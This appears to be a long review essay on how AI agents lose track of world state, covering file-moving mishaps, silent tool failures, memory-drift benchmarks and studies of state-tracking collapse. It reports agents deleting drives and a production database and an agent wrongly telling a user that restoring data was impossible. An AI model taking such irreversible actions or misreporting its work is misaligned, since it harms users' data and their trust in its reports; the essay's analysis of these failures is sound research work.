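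Checking after the move would still have helped. Gemini would have found that the files weren't on the desktop, and Gupta could have started looking elsewhere at once. The timing would have mattered more if the files really had been overwriting each other. With 20 files, 19 would have been gone by the end, but if Gemini had checked after the first move, it would have found a file where the folder should be and nothing lost, because renaming a file doesn't destroy it.

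A simpler safeguard, which a reader on Slashdot suggested, is to end the target with a backslash, as in `move foo bar\`. Windows then requires the target to be a folder, and the command fails with an error if the folder is missing. The example on Microsoft's page includes the backslash, but the page doesn't explain why. In effect, the agent states a precondition and Windows enforces it. This wouldn't help if the folder exists in the wrong place.

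A check can also repeat the fault it is meant to find. Suppose the harness garbled the path in both commands, and Gemini then listed `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` through the same harness. The command might read the same wrong location, show the files, and confirm the false estimate. Listing the whole desktop would be safer, because that command doesn't contain the suspect path. Printing the folder's full path, starting from the drive letter, would also expose the error.

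Gemini also wrote repeatedly that it could see only files inside the project folder, yet its shell commands had moved files out of it. With those limits, it could write to places it couldn't read, so it couldn't fully check its work. One reader argued that Gupta had misused the tool by asking it to work outside the project. If so, the harness should have refused to move the files out, because letting the agent move files to a place it couldn't see was worse than allowing both or blocking both.

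### When the agent gets a false report

A read-after-write check works only if the agent can trust what it reads. In a silent tool failure, the agent gets no indication that the tool failed. LLM-State's robot depended on a reliable success signal, and coding agents don't always get one.

Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported several such failures. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a user describes commands that failed with syntax errors while the editor displayed success. Cursor's staff called these known issues with the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent runs commands. An agent could have noticed the errors by reading the full output, but if it relied on the success label, it would have updated its estimate as if the commands had worked.

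A second bug gave the agent a false location. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, reiz_fizz reported that Cursor ran commands in the first project folder even when the agent had requested another. The harness then listed the requested folder as the agent's location. An agent looking for a file that existed only in the requested folder would therefore conclude that the file was missing. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug, wrote that the agent had no way to detect it, and recommended using full paths in every command.

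These failures come from the software around the model, so a stronger model wouldn't prevent them, though it might notice them sooner. User reports can't show how common silent failures are, because people post when something goes wrong and don't record how many commands worked.

Even an accurate check can mislead if it comes too early. Some programs take a moment to register a new folder. If an agent creates a folder and immediately moves a note into it, a check of the disk may find the file while the note-taking program still can't. Waiting two seconds and checking again may resolve the disagreement, but the agent has to know that a delay is possible.

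Other people and programs can also change things after a check. If Gemini confirmed that the folder existed and Gupta then renamed it, the next move would fail for a reason the check couldn't have caught. An agent can reduce this risk by checking just before it acts. For important actions, it's better to combine the check and the action in a single operation, as the trailing backslash does.

Checks also take time. If a silent failure has probability p and an unnoticed one costs L, a check that catches it is worth its cost c when

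p × L > c

If one command in 1,000 fails silently and each check takes two seconds, checking saves time on average when an unnoticed failure would waste more than 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Losing a day's work would waste far more than that, but a misplaced temporary file might not. The harness can reduce the time spent checking by running simple checks in code and calling the model only when the expected and actual results differ.

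### Actions that leave nothing to read back

Checking a deletion afterward is too late to prevent a mistake. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, the agent tried to remove a folder called "US" that it had created by accident. Windows apparently interpreted the garbled command as one to delete everything from the top of the drive. The agent inferred this from the log, which listed folders from all over the drive. Cursor's staff called it a serious bug.

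A similar error in June 2026 deleted the contents of a user's C: drive. According to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent was moving a folder when it ran a delete command with faulty quotation marks. The user had to reinstall Windows. Checking that the old folder was gone wouldn't have exposed the error, because deleting the whole drive would also have removed that folder.

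A check for a deletion therefore needs to cover what should remain as well as what should be deleted, and it has to start before the command runs. The harness could work out the full path, list what the command would delete, and stop if the list is longer than expected. Asking a person to approve the command is less reliable here because the command looks right on the screen, and the fault appears only when the harness passes it to Windows.

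A user in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* offered a tool that copies the target before a destructive command runs, so the owner can undo the deletion. The tool blocks commands it can't undo, such as deleting a whole drive. Cursor's staff acknowledged that their own protections didn't yet cover every variant of the quotation-mark problem.

### Deleting the right thing on the wrong system

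An agent can read every result correctly and still delete the wrong thing. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because he had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation mixed up the real systems and the ones that were safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the live site's network, services, and a database with years of course material.

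Tools that manage cloud systems typically keep a file listing everything they have built. If that file is missing, the tool has no record of the live site and may build a second copy. It may also treat the live site as the copy if it has the wrong version of the file. Nolan doesn't specify Grigorev's mistake, but a missing or mismatched file would fit the description.

A read-after-write check wouldn't have saved the database, because it would only have confirmed that the cloud service had carried out the deletion the agent ordered. Gemini misjudged the result of its own command, whereas Grigorev's automation started with wrong information about the system it was acting on. A useful check here would run before the command and use evidence from outside the faulty record. For example, a leftover duplicate shouldn't contain years of data or have visitors using it.

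Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the safety checks that should have stopped the deletion. Claude Code can ask for permission before certain actions, but a person who misunderstands the situation in the same way might approve the deletion too. A lock on the live database that the agent has no permission to remove would stop the agent from deleting it even if both were mistaken.

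### Repair when the estimate is wrong

After reading Gemini's transcript, Vanlightly was not sure he would want such an agent to try to fix a mistake it had discovered. Although the agent has a record of what it did, it would base the repair on the same false estimate that caused the damage.

To reverse a move, an agent needs the files' actual location, but Gemini had only the location it had intended. When the files weren't there, it decided that `mkdir` had probably failed. It then wrote that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location" and that it had lost the data. Only the first claim was correct. Admitting an error doesn't make an agent's new account of the disk any more accurate than the old one, though the harshness of Gemini's confession may have made it seem well founded.

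That same month, an agent from the AI coding service Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he tried it and it worked. Slashdot's excerpt quotes Lemkin's surprise, and Vanlightly also describes the recovery. Gupta, Lemkin and Grigorev all got their data back, and in each case a person did something the agent could not do or judged impossible.

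Vanlightly recommends using software outside the agent to prepare for recovery. That software can log each operation before carrying it out, keep old versions of data, record corrections without erasing what came before, and hold backups that the agent can't change. In Gupta's case, a log kept by the harness would have been enough if it gave the full path where each file ended up, because it would have pointed to the C: drive. The agent's own record contained only the garbled or intended path, so rereading it couldn't reveal where the files had gone.

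Two anecdotes in the frontpage discussion show how much such a record matters. One user's GitHub Copilot mangled a file, deleted it and tried to rebuild it from memory, but too little of the original was left in its context. Another user's Claude deleted a program's main file while trying to remove one unused function. It noticed the mistake and ran what the user considered the wrong undo command. The file was still restored, because the user had told Claude to save a version of the project after every command.

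## Outdated facts that remain in the agent's context

Sometimes an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though its record is correct and complete, unlike Gupta's agent, which had a wrong record of where the files went.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated shopping assistant. The user orders 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. Later the user cuts the order to 7 packs a week. When the user asks for the total for a two-week trip, the right answer is 14, but an agent that reuses the earlier total answers 20.

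They count a lasting gap between the agent's estimate and the world as state drift only if the needed fact is in the agent's context and the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. An agent with this kind of drift needs to work out which version is current, whereas an agent that never received the fact needs to look again or search better.

### Missing facts and unused facts

In *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, a single-author preprint from January 2026, an agent writes down what it takes to be true, and a program compares the notes with the true state at every step. The drift score is the share of true facts that the notes omit or get wrong. If there are ten facts and the notes omit two and misstate one, the score is 0.3. An agent that could keep more of its earlier text drifted almost exactly as much as one that could keep less.

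The preprint attributes the drift to changes that the agent didn't observe. In one task, for instance, a resource can run out without any message to the agent. More context can't supply a fact the agent never received, so this result doesn't show that more context fails to help with facts it did receive. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from two small tasks and one old 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2B-it, and the preprint uses the length of the agent's reasoning to measure its coherence. The step-by-step comparison with the truth is a good method, but the experiment can't support the preprint's broad conclusion that drift is a structural limit of keeping state in words.

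In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, leaving the current version in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for the newer Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new errors across both models gave the outdated answer.

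Like Gemini with the Tea, however, the models may have favored the outdated facts because they had learned them in training. One early statement, for example, correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "update" named Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of training from a preference for old statements.

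### How many failures are drift?

To estimate how common drift is, Fan and colleagues had a language model label failures on three existing benchmarks. The judge works through a fixed list of questions and stops at the first one that explains the failure:

1. Was the needed fact missing from the context?
2. Is the benchmark's own answer unclear?
3. Did the agent misunderstand what it had to provide?
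4. Was the answer right but in the wrong format?
5. Should the agent have declined to answer?
6. Did the agent bring up the current value and then reason badly from it?

A failure counts as drift only if none of these applies and the answer matches an outdated or wrongly applied version of a fact that still held. The researchers drop cases that fit no category. A second pass then tries to move each drift case into another category, and it moved 32 to 47 percent of them.

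| Benchmark | Task | Failures labeled | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, with all the evidence supplied | Questions about past chats | 36 | 44.4% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | Linked tasks over several sessions | 200 | 63.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | Linked tasks over several sessions | 200 | 38.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | Linked tasks over several sessions | 200 | 19.0% |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 16 | 62.5% |

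These are shares of failures, not of all answers. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 270 of 306 questions correctly, and the 16 cases of drift were about 5 percent of all questions.

The labels themselves are uncertain. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 on LongMemEval, but this measures agreement between two passes of the same DeepSeek model, which could make the same mistakes twice. The kappa is also inconsistent with the 77.8 percent agreement listed beside it, which for a yes-or-no decision allows a kappa of at most about 0.58.

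When GPT-4o judged the same failures, it agreed with DeepSeek on 25 of 36. Chance alone would give about 51.5 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. DeepSeek labeled 23 failures as drift and GPT-4o labeled 20, with 16 in common. The published 44.4 percent cautiously counts only those 16. However, on 12 cases selected to include many disputed ones, one human annotator found one case of drift and another found three, while the judge found six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits. The MemoryArena rates deserve even less confidence, because no judge from another model family confirmed them.

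Drift in this sense also includes errors about facts that never changed. In one LongMemEval case, a user mentions a 5-gallon fish tank, talks at length about a 20-gallon one, and refers once to a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. Asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the agent leaves one out and answers two. Such omissions may be more common than the use of outdated facts when all the evidence is present. On questions that combine several conversations, 10 of 14 failures were drift, compared with 2 of 8 on questions written to test changed facts.

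Fan and colleagues argue that drift isn't caused by too little reasoning. In their test of 50 questions, DeepSeek scored 84 percent with reasoning off and 76 percent with it on. Reasoning fixed three answers and spoiled seven, too few changes to show whether it helps or hurts. The test gives no sign that reasoning helps this model, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

### What memory systems did and didn't fix

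A memory system stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. Many systems search by similarity, which gives no reason to prefer the latest version of a fact. If the question is which team a player is on now, every stored version mentions the player, including the outdated ones. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of keeping memories that always returned the same top result. When the facts had no dates, switching between the two still changed accuracy by 29.5 points for one model reading the results and 65.6 for another, a difference that a test of only the top result would miss.

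Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to test memory systems directly, with 322 questions about simulated conversations. A program generates the changes in state and computes both the correct answer and the answer an agent would give if it relied on old state. Every dependency is explicit in the conversations, so the agent doesn't have to guess that one fact affects another.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 14.9 percent of the time when it read the whole transcript. The memory systems Mem0 and A-Mem scored 17.7 and 19.9 percent. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, usually made the mistake being tested, so they don't indicate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use.

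Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem, reached 36.3 percent. In StateMem, a language model turns each message into short facts and records which facts depend on others. When a message replaces a fact, the system hides the old version, and a program flags everything that depended on it. In the snack-pack example, the program would flag the total of 20 after the change to 7 a week, and the model would then recompute it.

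Hiding replaced facts produced most of the improvement, raising the score from 17.4 to 29.8 percent. Following the dependencies slightly lowered the score, which was 37.3 percent without that step, because in long conversations StateMem also marked facts that were still good as doubtful. But *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that after a fact was corrected, removing a conclusion drawn from the old version raised accuracy on later questions from 90.7 to 99.6 percent. A system therefore needs to remove the conclusions that no longer follow and keep the rest.

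A simpler method did better than StateMem. Fan and colleagues gave the answering model the full transcript and what a memory system had retrieved. The model had to list each relevant change in order, with its turn number, before it answered. On a sample of 60 conversations, this raised the score of Mem0 with DeepSeek from 28.3 to 71.7 percent. A control prompt with the same text and word limit, but only general instructions to extract information, reached 56.7 percent. So 15 of the 43 points came from tracing the changes, and the rest came from rereading the transcript and taking notes.

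The choice of memory system hardly mattered after that. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, five of the six systems scored the same 56.7 percent, including one that had scored 5 percent on its own. The model was evidently working from the transcript. This method doesn't help when the transcript is too long to fit in the context window, which is the main reason to have a memory system.

The benefit of tracing also depended on the test. On LongMemEval with DeepSeek, tracing changed scores by −5 to +5 points relative to the control. This result weakens the claim that explicit state succeeds where reasoning fails, especially since listing changes before answering is a form of reasoning.

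### Why an old value can win

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value from a model's internal activity. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 percent, so the model still had the information but didn't use it.

Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. In a simplified model with one current value and k old ones, let c be the attention score of the current value and o the score of each old one. The current value's share is

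eᶜ / (eᶜ + k eᵒ)

If all the attention scores are equal and there are eight old values, the current value gets a ninth of the attention. To get half, its score has to exceed the others by ln k, where k is the number of old values. That is about 2.1 for eight and 4.2 for 64. This explains how repeated changes can cause errors even when the text doesn't get longer. Real models have many layers and can do better. Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors in several open models by shifting attention toward the current value, though only for questions that asked for the value directly.

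Strong models can keep track of a fact when each new value simply replaces the old one. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 old values. But in logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations, where each change depends on earlier ones, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. With only the logs, the model has to reconstruct the state step by step, and accuracy on such tasks can drop sharply as the number of variables grows.

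Dates help a model choose the current version of a fact only if they are right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside a correct reading from a calendar or similar tool. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note. But when the note was made to look newer than the reading, the model followed it every time in the hardest version of the test. The larger models were easier to mislead because they could read the dates correctly. A harness could cause the same problem by accident if it copies an old fact into a summary and stamps it with the date of copying.

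### Errors in the estimate and errors in using it

An agent that fails after a series of changes may have misidentified the current state, or identified it correctly and still done the task badly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, try to distinguish these two causes. A simulated user describes a task over many turns, replacing some requirements and withdrawing others. The 125 test tasks include programming, arithmetic and database queries. The agent has to track the user's current request rather than a physical world.

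Their system, StateForge, has a language model update a list of current requirements after each turn. It removes withdrawn requirements and any conclusions drawn from them, and puts the list near the end of the agent's context. The four scores below come from Qwen3.5-122B and are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent receives | Mean score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The changing dialogue | 0.367 | |
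| The dialogue and StateForge's list | 0.467 | 0.100 |
| The dialogue and the exact final requirements | 0.549 | 0.082 |
| The final task in one turn | 0.778 | 0.229 |

Of the total gap of 0.411, an imperfect tracker recovers 0.100, with a 95 percent interval from 0.030 to 0.171. An estimated 0.082 is lost because StateForge's list contains errors. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the gap, is lost even with a perfect list.

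The same model scores 0.778 on the clean task, so that doesn't mean more than half of the problem is poor problem-solving. The comparison is imperfect because the agent gets the exact requirements only at the last step, with the whole old dialogue still in its context. It still reads every withdrawn requirement and may rely on conclusions it drew from them. The 0.082 is also uncertain, because StateForge supplies its list throughout the conversation, while the perfect list arrives late. This puts the perfect list at a disadvantage, so the true effect of estimation errors could be larger.

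The dialogue's length alone explains little of the loss. When the user gave the final task at the start and then added neutral messages, the score was 0.734, only 0.044 below the score on the clean task. The old requirements probably cause much of the remaining gap. Deleting only the withdrawn requirements from the dialogue, while still supplying the exact list, would test this more directly.

The evidence for StateForge's particular design is weaker. In a separate run, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap that took the same resources to produce scored 0.441, a difference well within the noise. The agent may simply benefit from a fresh statement of the task near the end. In a test with live tools, having the user restate the final request removed all of the measured loss.

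The problem affects more than one model. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2 percent of the tasks when it got them in one turn, but 18.4 percent after the hardest series of changes. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 60.8 to 22.4 percent.

### When to update, keep or ignore

An agent that always trusts the latest message will make different mistakes. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack to test for three failures. In a Failed Stay, the model abandons a correct belief that the evidence still supports. In a Failed Update, it doesn't revise its belief properly after a correction. In a Failed Isolation, an irrelevant message changes an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

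In one task, the model has to find a hidden rule about three numbers. Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers increase, that their sum is above 10, or that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. The model first learns that 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden rule. Those numbers add up to 12, so the sum rule is ruled out and the other two remain. Then the model learns that this information was wrong and 3, 8, 1 follows the rule. Now only the sum rule is possible, so the model has to restore it and drop the other two. An agent that had kept only a list of the remaining rules couldn't do this, because the sum rule would no longer be on the list.

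In the other task, the model uses instrument readings to find a fault in a circuit. In both tasks, a program works out exactly which answers are still possible after each turn. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the rule task.

| Version | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
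| Trained on the rule task | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

A case counts as a failure if any of three attempts goes wrong, so these rates are higher than single-attempt rates. If the attempts were independent, a Failed Stay rate of 47 percent would mean a failure rate of about 19 percent per attempt.

Telling the model to recheck all the evidence after a correction didn't help here, but reinforcement learning did. The reward was the number of answers in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. For example, the model got 0.5 if it listed two rules when only one of them was still possible. Across both tasks and two models, training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9 percent. It also made the models better at ignoring irrelevant messages, although the training examples contained none.

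The irrelevant messages included flattery, pressure and appeals to authority, and the appeals to authority did the most harm. In BeliefTrack, appeals to authority are never evidence, but in real work a message from an expert may be a good reason to change a belief. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could ignore legitimate feedback.

Real changes are also often implied. In Chao, Bai and colleagues' *STALE* (2026), a user who commutes by bicycle later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer this. The ramification problem thus also arises in conversation. The best model tested, from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 percent of the time.

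Some of these inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat the Portland address as no longer valid, but the user could be on a trip. An agent that marked the address as doubtful and asked the user would follow the evidence more closely than one that replaced it.

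## Testing how much state an agent can track before it fails

Many tests of outdated facts involve only one or two values, such as how many snack packs a user now orders, but a house or a code base has hundreds of facts that change while the agent works. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) increased the number of facts in simulated worlds until agents failed. They report that success holds up as the world grows, then drops to nothing over a narrow range of sizes, a change they compare to water coming to the boil.

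### Three worlds of adjustable size

Song and Cai built three simulators with exact rules, so a program can determine the true world state at every step. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to meet a series of subgoals. In GraphNav, it has to reach a target room through doors that may need keys or switches, and some paths are decoys. In ToolDAG, it runs software tools that need the outputs of earlier tools, and a call is invalid if any input is missing.

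Each world has two main settings. State size is the amount of state the agent must track at once. State dependency is the number of conditions an action relies on. At low dependency, opening a door might require only a key, while at high dependency it might also require a switch in the right position and another door already open.

The agent keeps its state estimate as structured notes and calls the model in three roles. The Planner chooses an action, the Updater revises the notes, and Self-Diag produces a self-diagnosis. After every action, a program measures state fidelity by comparing the notes with the true state.

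Song and Cai then record two steps for each failed run. τ_W is the step at which the agent's state estimate fails, as measured by fidelity. τ_A is the step of the first invalid action, meaning one whose preconditions don't hold in the true state. If τ_W comes before τ_A, the agent lost track of the world before it attempted an invalid action.

### How steep the drop is

The main grid has 16 combinations of size and dependency, with 100 runs of each. In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at size 20 or above. A finer scan, with dependency fixed at 1, put the model's critical size at about 14. Success depended mostly on size in StatefulPuzzle and on both size and dependency in GraphNav. Agents failed at lower settings in ToolDAG than in the other two.

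Small independent errors would produce a gentler slope. Suppose every extra fact adds the same risk of a fatal error, and that half of the runs succeed at size 14. Success at size n is then

0.5^(n/14)

which gives 78 percent at size 5 and 37 percent at size 20. Larger puzzles may also take more steps. If the risk grows with the square of the size, the figures are 92 and 24 percent, still far from 100 and zero. Something else must steepen the curve. Errors in the notes could lead to more errors, for example, or larger puzzles could run into a limit on the number of steps.

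The drop in StatefulPuzzle is probably larger than usual, because Song and Cai chose it as their main environment partly for its large drop. Picking the steepest curve from many settings tends to select one that is steep partly by luck. The other two environments show a similar pattern, so the drop is unlikely to be only luck, but we can't infer from this how common such drops are in ordinary tasks.

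Song and Cai also use "phase transition" loosely, as they acknowledge. In physics, a transition gets sharper as the system gets larger and becomes a true break in the limit of infinite size. They report a steep fall on a finite grid and make no such claim about agents.

The abstract of their paper states that stronger models reach the boundary later. The four critical sizes don't bear this out:

| Model | Critical size in StatefulPuzzle |
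|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.94 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |

GPT-4o-mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o but can track more state before it fails. Haiku 4.5 is over a year newer than both and generally better at agent tasks, but it fails with less state than either. The critical size may depend as much on how well a model handles this particular set of prompts and notes as on its general ability. The paper concludes only that the boundary differs from model to model.

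### Which fails first, the state or the action?

Among failed runs with recorded failure times for both the state estimate and the action, the state estimate failed first in 71 to 78 percent, depending on the environment and model. The median lead was two steps for every environment and model. The action rarely failed first, so in most of the remaining runs the two must have failed at the same step.

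In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku 4.5's fidelity averaged 84 percent three steps before the first invalid action, 68 percent two steps before, 51 percent one step before, and 39 percent at the action itself. The decline was almost the same for GPT-4o-mini and in the other two environments. The average fell gradually, but fidelity may have dropped suddenly in individual runs. If the notes in each run went wrong all at once, but at different steps in different runs, the average would still slope down smoothly.

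Song and Cai conclude that the agent acts on a corrupted picture of the world. This is plausible, but the agent's design makes state errors likely to appear before invalid actions anyway. The Planner works from the written notes. A competent Planner picks actions whose preconditions hold in the notes, so its actions become invalid only once the notes and the world disagree. The order of the errors therefore doesn't show that state tracking is harder than planning. Checking whether each invalid action relied on an error in the notes would be more informative.

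Researchers can also correct the notes and see whether the agent recovers. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAGMA-Bench* with simulated robots that sort, deliver and tidy up while people change the instructions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It did worse when a second copy of the model summarized the task state at each step than when it read the full history. When the simulator supplied an accurate list of completed and remaining goals, the agent did better than with the full history.

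So an accurate state estimate helps, at least for this model, though the model's success rate was very low throughout (5.7 percent on undisturbed tasks with the full history). But the written notes were sometimes incomplete, and this caused some of the failures. Song and Cai's agent may have the same weakness. If so, the three-call design caused part of its collapse, and an agent using the same model with its full history might fail later or less suddenly.

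*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) shows how a model can lose information it needs when it rewrites its notes. In the tests, models read a log of who gained or lost access to which computer service, then decided whether a service may act now. Qwen2.5-14B kept a ledger of current permissions and rewrote it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance, and the permission in question appeared in only 8 of 80 final ledgers. The model had dropped entries it classified as inactive and never restored them, even though it used an average of only 171 of the 256 tokens available. When the same model saw one line of the log at a time, it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly.

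### Could falling fidelity serve as an alarm?

A two-step lead suggests that a harness could stop an agent before it takes an invalid action. However, the harness would need the true state to measure fidelity, and that is available in a simulator but not in someone's home. In a home, it would have to watch for something that correlates with low fidelity, such as contradictions in the notes.

Using the signal as an alarm would also require knowing how often it appears in successful runs. Song and Cai measured its lead time only in runs that failed. Suppose 10 percent of runs fail, and an alarm catches three-quarters of those but also goes off in a fifth of the successful ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it would give 75 useful warnings and 180 false ones.

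*World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that naturally occurring warning signs predict failure only weakly. The paper, released in September 2026 ahead of a conference the next year, examines how errors develop in puzzles, customer service, household tasks and question answering. Song and Cai measured each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that the sign is stronger in a run that fails than in one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deliberately put an agent under stress in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. In simulated customer service, stress that arose naturally early in a run predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty alone predicted them about as well.

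Waiting for an invalid action is no better, because an agent can keep acting validly long after it has lost track. *World Model Science* measures this gap by subtracting fidelity from the action's validity, which is 1 if the action is valid and 0 if not. In a test of general research tasks, the gap reached 0.857 at the steps where the agent drew intermediate conclusions. Even if all those actions were valid, fidelity averaged only about 14 percent. In Gupta's case too, the command that moved the files was valid, so waiting for an invalid action would not have caught the error.

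In ALFWorld, agents quickly abandoned incorrect beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Song and Cai call such beliefs shallow. These agents don't get stuck in a false belief as Gemini did with the Tea, so an alarm that halted a run at the first sign of error would often do so just before the agent corrected itself.

### Sharp collapse or a slow decline

Other experiments mostly find a gradual decline rather than the sudden drop Song and Cai found. On Guo and Guo's access logs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 83 percent after 8 events to 48 percent after 256, where guessing gives 50 percent. A second measure, which ignores any general bias toward yes or no, fell at each of the six lengths tested. When Guo and Guo varied the causes separately, adding more changes to the permission in question made almost no difference, but adding events about other permissions or making the log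 longer noticeably lowered accuracy.

The results disagree partly because the experiments measure different things. Guo and Guo ask about a single permission. A puzzle run succeeds only if the agent gets many facts right, so a small change in its accuracy on each fact can make a large difference to its chance of success. If errors are independent and the chance of getting each fact right falls from 99 to 90 percent, the chance of getting 20 facts right falls from 82 to 12 percent.

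The scale of a graph can also make a constant risk of error per step look like a sudden collapse. This happens when each mark on the axis stands for tasks ten times longer than the last.

In practice, an agent's risk of making a mistake often changes as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At each turn, the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total. The state is a single number and the task needs no planning. Qwen3-32B almost never got the first turn wrong, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, it would have had to get about one turn in 22 wrong from the start.

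They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models also made more mistakes when the record contained errors, but models that reason before answering did not.

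*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real tasks. In software engineering, 40.4 percent of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 percent of steps that followed a correct one. Task difficulty probably explains some of this difference, since an agent makes more mistakes throughout a hard task. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the records so that only the errors change.

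Clustered errors alone can't make long tasks fail more often than a calculation assuming independent errors predicts. If 100 errors are scattered at random across 100 runs, about 63 runs have at least one, but if the errors come ten to a run, only ten runs do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) overlooks this when it attributes unexpectedly steep declines to correlated errors. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded in 22.2 percent of long tasks, while its score on short ones predicted 33.0 percent. A more likely cause is that errors become more frequent in longer tasks, or harder to undo. Across all ten models tested, average success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, then held roughly steady at 52.1 percent on very long ones.

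Averages can mislead in the other direction. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, as the researcher Toby Ord first argued, or declines, as he later argued. The data come from many tasks of different lengths and can't show which is true. Suppose half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, and in the other half it fails at each step with probability one half. Overall, 25 percent of runs fail at the first step. Of those still going, 17 percent fail at the second step and 10 percent at the third. The overall failure rate falls because runs on the hard tasks drop out early, even though the risk within each task stays constant.

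The same mixing of tasks can also hide sudden drops in performance. If every kind of task had a sharp limit, but at a different size, average performance would still decline gradually as size increased. To find out whether such limits exist, researchers would have to vary the size of one task while keeping everything else fixed, as Song and Cai did, and repeat this for many tasks chosen without looking at their performance curves.

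The evidence so far is consistent with errors building up gradually and then becoming hard to recover from when many facts depend on one another. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), where agents carry out long data analyses, accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of a task to the last. It also fell sharply as requests relied on more of the earlier results. Agents were better at building up an analysis than at changing it or restoring an earlier version. Song and Cai write in *World Model Science* that their evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime, a weaker position than the title of their first paper suggests.

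### What newer models can track

The four models in the StatefulPuzzle scan are much less capable than those of late 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 don't reason before they answer. Reasoning helps a lot with this kind of task. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four additions in one answer without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could do over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

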